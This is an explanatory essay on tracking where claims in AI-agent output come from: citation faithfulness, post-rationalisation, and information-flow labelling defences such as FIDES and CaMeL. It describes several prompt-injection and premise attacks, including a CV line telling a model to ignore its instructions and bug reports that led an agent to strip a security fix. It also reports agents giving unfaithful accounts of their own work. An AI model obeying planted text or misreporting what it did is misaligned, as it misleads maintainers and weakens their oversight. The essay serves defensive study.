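# Provenance labels for third-party claims in language model output

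## How the source of a reason gets lost in a model's output

A provenance label records where a claim or a piece of data came from. Newspapers have long used such labels, as when they put "police said" before an account of an arrest. Language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, read a great deal of text that neither their user nor the company operating them wrote, and they pass on statements from it. Such a statement, true or false, is a third-party claim, whether it came from a document, a comment, a web page or the output of a tool. When the model repeats the claim without a label, a later reader cannot tell a stranger's opinion from something the model found out itself.

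For *What Breaks When Facts Become Stories?*, Park, Yang and Vaniushkina (2026) had three small commercial models summarise 2,000 news articles and used other models to compare each summary with its article. They counted any contested claim that had lost its attribution as "claim laundering", and found it in 44.9% of the summaries. That figure is an average across three judging models that differed widely in strictness (the standard deviation is 24.5 points), so it shows little more than that the fault is common. In *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) found the same fault when chatbots answered questions about a collection of documents on TikTok. For example, a senator's opinion at a hearing was presented as an uncontested statement about the app's dangers. One person annotated 40 answers in that study, which is enough to describe the fault but not to estimate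 how often it occurs.

### One stream of text

An agent is a language model that can keep using tools, such as a file reader, a web search or a command line, until it finishes a task. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Software around the model first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, notes on the working folder and the user's request. The model outputs either a final message or a call to a tool, such as one that opens a file. After a tool call, the software runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again with the longer text. This can happen hundreds of times before the model stops calling tools and writes its final message. By then the main product is often code on disk, which the message describes.

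The software stores the user's words and tool output as separate items, so it can always tell them apart. The model receives them as one sequence of tokens (word fragments), with tags marking who is speaking. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that models rely more on how a passage sounds than on the tag around it. As a result, the model does not reliably use the information about origin when it writes.

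The source of a reason can also get lost when a conversation is condensed. When a Codex session grows too long, the software replaces the conversation with a shorter list of items. In an early version, the replacement was a summary written by the model. A comment that came in as tool output can appear in such a summary as a fact with no source. An agent's own notes can instead gain authority they never had. Bronder (2026), in *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, imagines an agent that concludes from a half-read thread that a customer has the enterprise plan, and saves the conclusion without checking it. Four days later, the memory store returns it with a record number and a timestamp, which make it look like the result of a lookup.

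Bronder's tests, which used one model, Claude Opus 5, on one artificial task, leave it unclear how much the packaging itself matters. The model adopted a planted false answer in 14 of 24 trials when a tool result contained it (7 of 24 in a repeat), and in none when an earlier assistant message did. But when Bronder announced a plain-text record in advance and put the false answer there, the model adopted it in all 60 trials. It seems the model will also adopt an answer from ordinary text if it has reason to treat that text as part of the task.

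### Pull requests and the filename check

Programmers who share a body of code usually change it through pull requests, which are proposed changes that others review before someone merges them. A pull request shows the lines added and removed, along with the pull request metadata: a title, a description, and commit messages in which the author notes what each step of the change does. The author also gives the rationale, or the reasons for the change, in this metadata. On GitHub, the largest site for this kind of work, authors now include humans, simple bots and coding agents, and *How Humans, Bots, and Agents Communicate About Vulnerabilities in Pull Requests* (2026) compares these three groups. Automated tests run first on a proposed change. An AI reviewer, a language model that comments on the change or approves it, may then inspect it, followed ideally by a person who knows the code.

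Take an invented case. A web application lets people upload files, and before it saves one, a few lines of code reject any filename that would place the file outside the upload folder. A maintainer opens an issue, a public discussion thread, asking for simpler upload code. An outsider with no role in the project comments that the filename check is redundant, because a library the application uses already rejects such names. The maintainer hands the issue to an agent. The agent reads the thread, removes the check, and runs the tests, which pass because none of them tries a bad filename. Then it opens a pull request with this description:

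> Simplifies the upload code. The check is redundant.

With a provenance label, the same description would run:

> This change simplifies the upload code. According to a comment on the issue, from an outside account with no rights over this code, the check is redundant because the library already rejects unsafe names. Nobody has verified that claim.

The label records the comment, its author's standing in the project, and the absence of any check. (Bronder's test records had a "support_status" field for the last of these, set to "unchecked".) A reader of the labelled version learns more about the evidence, though less about the library. *Standing, Not Truth* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) borrows a rule from the formal logics that computer scientists use for access rights. The rule is that whoever hears a claim learns only that someone said it, and needs a further rule to infer the claim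 itself. The unlabelled description states the claim without showing that this inference was made.

Something close to this happened in an experiment. Przymus, Happe and Cito (2025) wrote 51 misleading bug reports for *Adversarial Bug Reports as a Security Risk* and gave them to a leading automated repair agent, and 90% of them led to the patch the attacker wanted. In one report, the reporter complained that a recent security fix in Django, a widely used web framework, was breaking legitimate pages and asked for its removal, and the agent removed it. The review text on the pull request, apparently from GitHub's Copilot, gave the issue's number but described the deleted lines as "now-unused", which was not the reporter's reason. Unlike the invented comment, the bug report also included an explicit request for the change, so the result does not isolate the effect of the false reason.

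The statement "nobody has checked this" is harder to get right than it looks, because often only the agent saw what was checked. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) sorts 339 misstatements in agents' accounts of their own work. In 16.5% of them, the agent had actually made an edit or run a check but presented it as proof of some other effect it had not established. An agent would make this kind of misstatement if it wrote "tests pass, so the check is redundant."

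### Four questions about a claim and its source

People arguing about sourcing tend to conflate four questions: whether a claim is true, whether a source supports it (the claim follows from what the source contains), whether the model used the source it names (which researchers call citation faithfulness), and whether the claim is credited to the right source among the several the model read (source attribution). The filename check can be varied so that the answer is yes to some of these questions and no to others.

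| What happened | True? | Supported by a source? | Named source used? | Right source credited? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The commenter makes the claim flatly and the agent names the comment, but the library accepts unsafe names | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The commenter wrote that the library "probably" rejects unsafe names; the agent drops the "probably" and names the comment; the library does reject them | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
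| The comment and the library's documentation both contain the claim; the agent relies on the comment but names the documentation, which it never opened | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, as far as the texts show |
| The agent reads both, only the comment contains the claim, and the agent names the documentation | Yes | Yes | For background only | No |

Even a perfect label would not resolve the case in the first row. The maintainer would know whom to doubt, but somebody would still have to test the library. Whether a check is redundant depends on how existing code works, and agents are not especially good at judging that. In *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026), coding agents' claims about how existing code works were wrong 13.5% of the time, compared with 5.5% for their claims about what the task required.

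Dropping a "probably" from a source's claim is known as claim smoothing. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) finds that agents writing reports from sources frequently oversimplify and state conclusions that the evidence they cite does not support. A reader who follows the citation will find that the source is on the right subject but makes a weaker claim.

Use and support differ because a text can influence a decision without justifying it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes this distinction in its survey of the field. The case in the third row is hard to detect in practice because nothing in the texts reveals it. Anyone who checks the documentation will find the claim there and be satisfied, even though the agent relied on a stranger's statement of it.

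Misattribution is easier to detect, provided someone checks the claim against each source separately. *ProvenanceGuard* (Alvarez, Rajan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an answer that credits a clinical-trial result to a patient's chart. A misattributed claim can still be true. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) reports that many claims in web-search answers are supported by a different cited page from the one next to them, or by a search result the answer never cites. For ChatGPT, claims backed only by uncited results scored nearly as high for factuality (3.33) as claims backed by the adjacent citation (3.47). The claims that scored poorly were the roughly 15 to 20% that no retrieved page supported. A claim's attribution and its accuracy therefore need separate checks.

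### Labels for claims and labels for AI authorship

The more familiar labels on AI output, such as a notice that a picture came from an image generator or a line in a commit message that names a coding agent as co-author, record who or what made the thing but not where its contents came from. The agent's pull request could carry an accurate notice of AI authorship without showing the maintainer that the reason for the change came from an outsider. If a human programmer copied the comment into a hand-written description, the source would be lost in the same way, and the description would correctly have no AI notice.

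Treating proof of who made a claim as evidence that the claim is true can do harm. Louck and colleagues tested agents that choose between software packages using descriptions written by the packages' publishers. In one version they attached a valid digital signature, which proves who published a package but not whether the publisher's claims are true. A false claim about a rival package still swayed the agent's choice in 69 of 72 trials, compared with 72 of 72 without the signature, and in half the replies the model cited the signature as a reason to believe the claim.

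### Prompt injection, and harm without an instruction

Security researchers have mostly studied third-party text as a source of prompt injection, in which someone places text in material a model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in his CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve him for interview. This can work because current models enforce no boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt. David C doubts that anyone will ever completely prevent such attacks, and advises limiting what the system can do when one succeeds.

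The comment about the filename check makes a claim about a library and contains no instruction, so a filter that looks for hidden commands won't catch it. Issue threads exist to collect such claims, and the agent is supposed to take them into account. Louck and colleagues call the hostile version a premise attack. Theirs was a one-sentence claim in a package's own description that a competing package was no longer in development. It succeeded every time against the agent in their main test. Across thirteen other agents it succeeded in 50.7% of decisions, but the danger depends heavily on the model, since the attack almost always worked on some and never worked on others.

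A false claim can mislead a model even when no attacker planted it. In *XYEval*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) added plausible but wrong suggestions, such as "I think the issue is in...", to standard programming tasks. Claude Opus 4.8's success rate on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real GitHub issues, fell from 90.0% to 75.5%, and GPT 5.5's fell from 80.5% to 64.0%. Those suggestions were written in the user's voice, and an agent has more reason to defer to its user than to a third party. But an agent that has lost track of who made a suggestion cannot adjust how much it defers.

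### Four views on what to do

One view is that the model should cite its own sources, since it can name the comment as it writes the sentence. Another is that this should be left to the surrounding software, which can attach an integrity label, a security mark kept outside the model that records how far the system trusts a piece of data. A third is to leave the output alone and work out the source afterwards, for instance by context attribution, which estimates which parts of a model's input caused a given output. The last is to give up on labelling the rationale, and either withhold it from the reviewer or check it before anyone relies on it. Here, that means deleting the sentence about redundancy, or passing the library a bad filename to see what it does.

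Citations written by a model and records kept by software differ most in reliability. A model can cite documentation it never opened. Software that logs every input will not make that mistake, but its log may show only that the comment entered the prompt, not whether the word "redundant" came from it. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models (2026)* distinguishes a message's claimed origin, its position in the conversation, and an origin that someone has authenticated by other means. It shows that a reader who has only text that outsiders can write cannot recover the true origin from that text. For example, the outsider who wrote the comment could have signed it "the library's maintainers".

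A label can also be lost when the text is passed on. A second agent condensing the pull request for a release note may cut a phrase such as "according to a comment", and a mark stored in one program may never reach the next. Even if the label survives, readers may not act on it. If AI reviewers and tired maintainers approve the labelled description as readily as the unlabelled one, the label has protected nobody, and withholding or checking the rationale looks better. The label might still be useful in a post-hoc audit of what the agent did and on what grounds. After an uploaded file has landed in the wrong folder, for example, somebody will want to know whose claim led to the check being removed.

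## Letting the model cite its own sources

The simplest way to avoid losing a source is to have the model name it while writing. When the agent in the filename example writes "the check is redundant", it could link to the outsider's comment beside those words. A maintainer who doubted the claim would follow the link, see who wrote the comment, and decide whether to test the library.

The best argument for letting the model cite its own sources is that no other part of the system is so well placed to do it. The surrounding software can record that forty comments and six files entered the prompt, but not what a given sentence is supposed to mean or which of those texts bears on it. The model writes the sentences, so it can cite a source for one claim and omit the citation for the next, which it worked out by running a test. Readers also know how to use citations. A bracketed number takes up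 almost no room and lets them check the claim immediately instead of asking for a log days later.

### How models cite

Most systems that cite sources use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a collection for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the prompt. To get citations during generation, the developer numbers the passages and tells the model to mark each sentence with the number of its source. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, gave their models five numbered passages and told them to end every sentence with exactly one number in square brackets, or to reply "I don't know" if the passages did not contain the answer. The model produces "[2]" by predicting what comes next, as it does for any other text, and no separate mechanism links the number to the passage.

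The alternative is to add citations after the model has written the whole answer, by searching for a passage that supports each statement. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) describes two versions of this. In one, the model answers before any search. In the other, it reads retrieved documents first, but the citations come from a new search that doesn't take those documents into account. Wallat and colleagues consider both unfaithful by design, because the citations don't reflect how the model reached its answer.

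Cohere's *RAG Citations* describes two citation modes. The default, called "accurate", writes the answer first and then maps citations onto it. "Accurate" here refers to how well each citation lines up with the finished text. Cohere says the "fast" mode inserts citations inline, "at the exact moment the model uses" a piece of context. That wording implies that the citations record what the model used, which the experiments described below give reason to doubt. The default mode resembles the design that Wallat and colleagues think is less likely to be faithful.

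Anthropic's *Citations* describes a newer kind of interface that returns the exact quoted span with a pointer to the document. The developer sends the documents with the question and turns citations on, and software splits each document into sentences. As the model answers, it outputs references to those sentences in a fixed format, and the software converts each reference into the quoted text and its location. If the document reads "The grass is green. The sky is blue." and the user asks about the colour of the grass, the answer "green" comes back with the first sentence, the document's number, and the character range 0 to 20. For PDFs, the location is a page number.

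Software fills in the quotation, so the model cannot garble it, but the model still chooses which sentence to point to. Anthropic states that its citation feature will not point to a document or location the developer did not supply, and that in the company's own tests it had better precision and recall than prompting.

Anthropic lets developers return search results from their own tools in citable form, which matters for agents. A developer could also pass in each comment from an issue thread as a separate block, so that a citation would lead to one comment. Showing the reader the commenter's standing in the project is harder. Each document has a "context" field for such metadata, but the model can only read it, not cite it, so the reader would see the comment's words without it. The document's title is returned with every citation, so a developer could put "outside account" there. Anthropic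 does not guarantee a citation for every value in a response, and warns that a prompt asking only for structured data may produce few or none. Its Managed Agents service does not support the feature.

For web search, OpenAI returns the address and title of each cited page and the position of the citation in the answer. Developers can also request a list of every address the model consulted, which is often longer than the list of citations. Google links parts of the answer to web pages. In its sample response, a sentence about a slight chance of rain is linked to two pages, with confidence scores of 0.63 and 0.65. OpenAI's interface reference defines a cited page as one "used to generate a model response". Like Cohere's description, this definition goes beyond what a citation can establish.

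### Precision and recall

Researchers usually score citations with two numbers. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the sentence they accompany. Citation recall is the share of sentences needing a citation that have one (or several) supporting them. Suppose the agent in the filename example gives this answer:

| Sentence | Citation | Does the source support it? |
|---|---|---|
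| The maintainer asked for simpler upload code. | The opening post of the issue | Yes |
| The filename check is redundant. | The outsider's comment | Yes |
| No other code depends on the check. | None | No source given |

Both citations support their sentences, so precision is 2/2, or 100%. Two of the three sentences that need a citation have a supporting one, so recall is 2/3, or 67%. If the agent now cites the library's documentation for the last sentence, and the documentation contains nothing about the application's other code, precision falls to 2/3 and recall stays at 2/3. An agent that cites only when the match is obvious will have high precision and low recall.

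The scores also depend on how strict the judge is, and the judge is usually another model. The judging prompts in *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a paper on training research agents, don't require citations for introductory phrases and transitions, but give any other uncited factual sentence a recall of zero. For precision, though, a source counts as relevant if it supports "some key points" of the statement. A citation could pass that test even if the statement left out the source's "probably", so precision figures from different papers are hard to compare.

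*Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) traces this pattern to two pieces of work from 2023. Rashkin and colleagues formally defined attribution as Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). Gao and colleagues then built ALCE, a benchmark that asks models to cite passages sentence by sentence, and its protocol became the usual one. Both concern whether the cited source supports the statement. The outsider's comment in the table above therefore counts as a complete success, although nobody has checked what it claims and the scores do not depend on whether the agent used it.

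### How well research agents cite

Research agents are a demanding test of citation because they search the web and write long reports with many sources. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) gathers results from two benchmarks. On DRBench, a set of 100 PhD-level tasks from 2025, the cited page supported the claim 78% of the time for OpenAI Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search. On DRACO, a set of 100 tasks drawn from real use of the search engine Perplexity, the best system scored 65% for citation quality. The benchmarks score different things, so the lower DRACO figure does not mean that agents got worse.

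In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) examined where citations go wrong in three open-source systems. In each system, several components search, summarise and take notes, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. They sampled sentences from each component across 20 tasks and had GPT-5 mini compare them with the material that component had received. Components that summarised one document at a time did best, with mistakes in 0.9% to 14.9% of sentences. The component that writes research notes in Nvidia's AI-Q made mistakes in 70.8%. Even so, 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports began with the orchestrator. About 31% of the orchestrator's errors were statements its material did not support, and the rest were citation errors, such as omitting a citation or relying on a note that had none. GPT-5 mini's verdicts matched those of human annotators on 76%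 of 50 test sentences, so these rates are approximate.

Some citation problems are easy to reduce. Citation recall rose by 5% when Hirsch and colleagues told the orchestrator to avoid uncited information and gave it raw snippets from the sources instead of the researchers' notes. Revision can undo such gains. In *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026), 68% of the reports from one commercial agent, Sonar, had no citations after the agent reflected on its drafts and rewrote them.

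### Post-rationalisation

An agent could score 100% on both measures without having used any source it cites. It might write a claim from memory, or from a text it does not name, and then attach a passage that fits. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalisation. In their example, a model is asked for Germany's capital and given one document stating that it is Berlin and another praising Berlin's nightlife. A model that takes the answer from the first document will cite that document, but a model that answers from memory and then looks for support may produce the same output.

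Under one definition, a citation is faithful if the model retrieved the cited document, the document supports the statement, and the document had a causal effect on the statement. The answer alone doesn't show whether there was a causal effect, so researchers test an expected consequence: adding irrelevant text to the prompt should not change a citation if the answer stays the same.

The researchers tested Command R+, which Cohere had trained to give cited answers. After the model answered a question from retrieved documents, they took a short phrase it had cited a source for, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of another document, and asked the question again. A bare phrase is no reason to cite a document, so they counted a citation to the altered document as post-rationalisation. Among answers in which the phrase reappeared, this happened 12% of the time when the altered document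 was chosen at random, 57% when it was one the model had identified as relevant but not cited, and 55% when it was one the model had cited for something else.

Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test in 2026 on a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and added a control that the original lacked. They ran the same prompts without the planted words and subtracted:

> attributable rate = P(cites the passage | words planted) − P(cites the passage | nothing planted)

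In their main version, the researchers planted four words from the model's own answer in a passage it had not cited. The control rate there is zero by construction, because removing the four words restores the original prompt and the model then repeats its original answer. The control matters more for passages the model had already cited for another sentence. If a citation anywhere in the answer counts, the model cited those passages 100% of the time without the planted words and 79% to 90% of the time with them. The high rate after planting came from how the researchers had picked the passages.

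In one of Khan and Bhuyan's cases, four added words changed which source the model cited. Asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, the model correctly named Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. They then appended "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited that summary, although the article was still in the prompt.

The table gives the attributable rates for the main version, in per cent. "Base" is the instruction-tuned model, and the other columns show three search agents that other teams trained from it.

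| Questions | Base | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ (Wikipedia) | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
| RAGTruth (web pages) | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

Khan and Bhuyan summarise the base model's results as roughly one unfaithful citation in seven on Wikipedia-based questions. That fits NQ and HAGRID, but the rate on QAMPARI is nearer one in eleven. The difference from the 57% for Command R+ could come from the model, the choice of phrase or the rule for counting, since all three differ between the studies. The control can't explain it, because it was zero for these results.

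Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that a model citing the doctored passage might just be following the instruction to answer from the passages, since the words do appear there. They did not check by hand how often this applies. This explanation seems weak in the Ledger case, where the planted words break off before naming a role.

### Memory or page?

The planting test shows that a citation can follow the wording of a passage, but not where the answer came from, since the model may well have read about Ledger in the article before citing the cartoon. Abbas and colleagues tested the source of answers directly by finding a value, typically a date, that appeared in both the answer and the retrieved passages, replacing it throughout the passages with a false one, and asking again. A model that now gave the false value had used the passages, and one that repeated the original had answered from memory.

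Between 1.2% and 15.7% of claims came from memory, depending on the model. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the rate rose from 1.2% for the smallest model to 13.3% for the largest. The rate also depended on how far the false date was from the original. For the 7-billion-parameter model, it was 4.6% when the date moved by two to five years and 16.3% when it moved by more than a century. In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of the claims from memory still carried a citation, about the same share as for claims taken from the passages. The largest Qwen model did better in about a quarter of cases, where it gave both the date in the passage and the date from memory and flagged that the source looked wrong.

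Abbas and colleagues also tried to catch claims the model made from memory, using standard software that checks whether a passage supports a claim. The four checkers they tried did no better than chance. They explain that a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer. But no passage in their experiment could agree, because they had removed the remembered date from all of them. A competent checker should have noticed the conflict, so the result may reflect flaws in these checkers more than limits of checking for support. Their explanation does hold in ordinary use, where the passage usually agrees with what the model remembers, and even a perfect checker would then approve the citation.

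All these tests used open models from 2024, which are far weaker than the models that run coding agents today. The effect clearly exists, but its size in current agents is unknown.

### What happens inside the model

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the parts of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that decide whether to cite. They asked each question twice, once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant one. Then they copied internal values from one run into the other and measured how far this shifted the model between opening a citation bracket and ending the sentence with a full stop. The technique, activation patching, shows which components affect the choice.

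They found that the decision to cite depends on many attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and many MLP layers, which process each position separately. An early layer detects that a name in the question, such as "Uganda", also appears in the document. Middle layers add to this signal, and late layers tip the decision towards the bracket. The process breaks easily, as disrupting one attention head removed over 60% of the citing behaviour. Restoring a single head typically brought back only 10% to 30%.

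When van Dort and Heuss used a factor of 1.2 to amplify the components that promote citing, the model supplied over 90% of the citations it had previously missed. When they weakened the components that citing depends on, 9 of 13 spurious citations disappeared. On HotpotQA, whose questions require several documents, amplification raised the share of answers citing exactly the right documents from 0.1% to only 2.4%.

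"Right" in these trials means that the model cited a document when it was relevant, so an adjustment that makes the model better at this might not make it cite the documents it used. Van Dort and Heuss suspect that the model cites and answers through separate, parallel processes, because its internal representation of the answer was not among the strongest influences on the bracket. But they did not trace how the model produces the answer, so the two processes may overlap more than they suspect.

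### Training for faithful citation

The three agents in Khan and Bhuyan's table had learned to search by reinforcement learning, with a reward when the final answer matched a reference. This training did not reliably make their citations more faithful. Search-R1 and ReSearch showed no significant difference from the base model on any dataset. R-Search scored higher than the base model on all four, but the difference was significant only on RAGTruth, at 3.0 percentage points. The study was probably large enough to detect a change of seven points, but it could have missed smaller ones.

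This is unsurprising, since the reward never depends on whether the model used the passage it cites. The comparison is limited because the agents had learned to run their own searches but here received five fixed passages. They might cite differently when searching for themselves.

Khan and Bhuyan propose making citation part of the training reward. During training, software would plant words from the model's answer in an uncited passage, run the model again, and penalise it if the citation moved. The test takes little compute and needs no judging model. Nobody has yet shown that it works, and a model could learn to ignore stray phrases at the end of a passage while still answering from memory and citing whatever fits. Date substitution would be a useful check on a model trained this way, because it tests something the training did not reward. Most other training aims at better-supported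 citations, which does not address post-rationalisation.

### When a supporting citation is enough

A defender of citations can reply that most readers do not care how the model arrived at a claim. A patient who asks whether two drugs interact wants to know if they do, and a reliable passage that confirms it is just as useful if the model remembered the answer and found the passage later. Lawyers often know a rule before they look up the authority for it. A good source is evidence for what it contains, whatever the model did with it, so Abbas and colleagues go too far when they object that a passage cannot confirm a claim the model did not draw from it.

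The reply fails when we need to know what led an agent to act. In the earlier example, the agent relied on the comment but cited the library's documentation, which contains the same claim. The agent's precision and recall are perfect, and a tool such as ProvenanceGuard, which compares a claim with each source separately, would not detect a problem. The maintainer merges the change without learning that an outsider prompted the removal of a security check.

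Omitting the comment may do no harm if the documentation is right. But a maintainer who knew about the comment might have asked who owned the account and what else they had requested, or whether the documentation describes the version of the library that the application runs. And if the account later turns out to be hostile, the project will want to find every change it influenced, but a search for citations of its comments will miss this one.

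Citations also attach to sentences, but an agent can act on a claim without writing it down. If the pull request reads only "Simplifies the upload code", it contains no claim about redundancy to cite, even though the comment led the agent to remove the application's check. OpenAI's list of consulted pages helps a little with the equivalent problem in web search, because it can include pages the answer never mentions. But like any log of inputs, the list does not show that a page had any effect.

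## Assigning labels from the data the model has read

Ordinary software outside the model should attach the labels. The model shouldn't record where a claim came from, because four stray words can move its citation, as they did in Khan and Bhuyan's test. In the filename example, the tool that fetches the issue thread receives each comment together with the account that posted it. The software can store the account's name next to the text. Nothing the outsider writes, including a false signature, will change that record, and it stays correct even if the model misreads the thread.

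Security engineers have long used this technique, called information-flow control (IFC), for instance to catch phone apps that leak private data. Software labels each piece of data as it arrives, works out a label for whatever the program makes from that data, and checks the label before the program does anything risky. A confidentiality label lists who may read the data. An integrity label, which matters more for provenance, records how much the system trusts the data or who could have written it.

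### How labels combine

The simplest scheme has two integrity labels, trusted and untrusted, and an output counts as trusted only if every input was:

> label(output) = label(input 1) ⊔ label(input 2) ⊔ ...

The symbol ⊔ stands for an operation called a join. Joining trusted with trusted gives trusted, and any join that includes untrusted gives untrusted. The formula also works when each label is a set of named sources. The join is then the union of the sets. If Ana and Ben could have written one file, and Ben and Carl another, a text based on both files gets the label {Ana, Ben, Carl}.

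For a call to a language model, the inputs are everything in the prompt. Program code shows which variables go into a sum, but no code shows which paragraphs a model used. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) therefore concludes that, for now, one can only assume that the output carries the labels of all the inputs. For the filename check, that gives:

| Data | Two-level label | Named sources |
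|---|---|---|
| The maintainer's request and opening post | Trusted | {maintainer} |
| The application's code | Trusted | {project} |
| The outsider's comment | Untrusted | {outside account} |
| The pull request description | Untrusted | {maintainer, project, outside account} |

A reviewer who sees the two-level label learns only that the prompt contained something untrusted, which could be any comment in the thread or a web page. If the label names its sources, the reviewer can look up the outside account's posts, find the remark about the filename check, and test the library. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) uses labels that name sources. Once an agent has fetched a page from phony.com, the software adds that name to the label of the whole computation and blocks the agent from writing to a destination that requires the user's own level of integrity.

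Even the named set includes everyone who could have influenced the description, which may be far more people than actually influenced it. A claim labelled "trusted" can still be false, since maintainers also make mistakes about libraries.

### How FIDES hides untrusted text

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, applied these rules to a planner, the software that decides at each step whether to query the model, call a tool or finish. In their basic version, the conversation has a running label. The label starts as trusted because the conversation contains only the developer's instructions and the user's request. Each tool result's label is then joined to the running label, and whatever the model produces next takes the running label. Before a consequential tool call, such as a payment, the software checks the label and refuses the call if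 it is untrusted. One untrusted email in the conversation therefore blocks every later payment.

Their full planner, FIDES, keeps such text out of the conversation. Suppose it ran the agent in the filename example. When the agent fetches the issue, the software labels each field of the result separately. The maintainer's opening post is trusted, so the model sees it as usual. The outsider's comment would lower the running label, so FIDES keeps the label trusted by storing the comment in memory and showing the model only a variable name, something like `#read_issue_0.comment`.

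The model can still use the comment without reading it. It can pass the variable to another tool, such as one that forwards the comment to a colleague, and the software fills in the text when it makes the call. It can also send a question about the comment to a second, isolated model that has no tools, which Simon Willison proposed in 2023 as the "Dual LLM pattern". The answer goes into a new variable that also takes the comment's label. If neither is enough, the planner can inspect the variable. The comment then enters the conversation, the running label drops to untrusted, and a policy that treats opening a pull request as consequential would block the request.

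Costa and colleagues add an exception for short answers. The planner can restrict the isolated model to a yes or no, and the label then records that the answer is a single bit. A policy may let such an answer guide a consequential action, since an attacker can hardly fit a hidden instruction into one bit. That policy is reasonable for their example, in which an agent checks whether an email asks for a meeting, but it would be a bad one for the filename check. "Is the check redundant?" is also a yes-or-no question, and the outsider could succeed just by getting the model to answer "yes" falsely.

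### The test results

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of 97 office, travel, banking and messaging tasks with 36 attacker goals. Using GPT-4o, an unprotected agent carried out the attacker's goal 152 times. An agent using FIDES with its policy checks switched off did so 21 times, so hiding the text stopped most attacks without the checks. With the checks on, no attack succeeded against any planner.

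Two choices in the evaluation weaken the result of zero successful attacks. AgentDojo has no integrity labels of its own, so Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it, whereas developers on a real project have to decide which fields to distrust before they have seen the attacks. Costa and colleagues also discounted by hand some attacks that AgentDojo had scored as successful, including any that altered a text without changing the agent's course of action or leaking data, but an altered text is the harm at issue for a pull request description.

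The protection cost a lot of completed work. The table gives the percentage of tasks GPT-4o completed when nobody was attacking.

| Planner | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Basic, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Averaged over the four columns, the checks cut the basic planner's score from 84% to 42%, and FIDES recovered only 8 of those 42 points. With o1, a reasoning model that handled the variables better, FIDES's lead over the basic planner with checks grew to 16 points. The policy caused many of the remaining failures by design. For example, several banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy forbids.

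The formal guarantee covers only direct flows of data. If the outsider's comment leads an agent to leave a file alone, the file keeps its trusted label even though the comment determined its contents. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026), which presents a rival tracker called NeuroTaint, reports that in its own tests FIDES missed 23 of 40 cases in which the influence ran through a decision, and raised a false alarm in 94 of 140 cases in which there was no influence.

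### CaMeL's fixed plan

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, is stricter about decisions. It works out the sequence of tool calls from the user's request, as code, so text that arrives later cannot add a step. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that CaMeL's plan therefore cannot depend on what the tools return, whereas FIDES can inspect a variable and revise its plan, but its label then drops. For the upload code, CaMeL might fix the steps as "read the thread, draft a patch, open a pull request" and have an isolated model draft the patch. The outsider's comment could not add a step that deletes a branch, but it could still lead the isolated model to treat the check as redundant. The patch would then go through unless a policy barred patches derived from outside text. In *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution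 Integrity*, Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026) call the missing property judgment integrity, which means that adding text that does not change the right answer should not change the agent's decision. In their example, a reviewing agent raises a paper's score because the paper calls itself the best work in its field. They rate CaMeL as fully protecting against injected instructions and forbidden data flows, but as providing no judgment integrity.

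### When everything is untrusted

The main weakness of labelling by input is that labels only accumulate. In *APPA* (2026), another labelling system for agents, a session's trust level can fall as the agent reads more, but ordinary reading never raises it. If a coding agent reads one outside comment at its third step, everything it writes at its three-hundredth still counts as untrusted, even a note about an unrelated file. Naming the sources doesn't solve the problem, because after forty comments the label lists every account in the thread and is no more useful to the reviewer than the log. Security researchers call this label creep or label explosion, and *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) warns that it can make agents unusable unless someone devises safe rules for relaxing labels.

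For a single model call, a label that names every input may be mostly right. In *Sightline*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied recorded calls from open-source programs and found that only 12 to 14% of the inputs had no visible effect on the output. But those prompts came from templates, in which a programmer had included each input for a reason. A coding agent's prompt fills up with whatever its tools return, so the share of irrelevant material is probably much higher.

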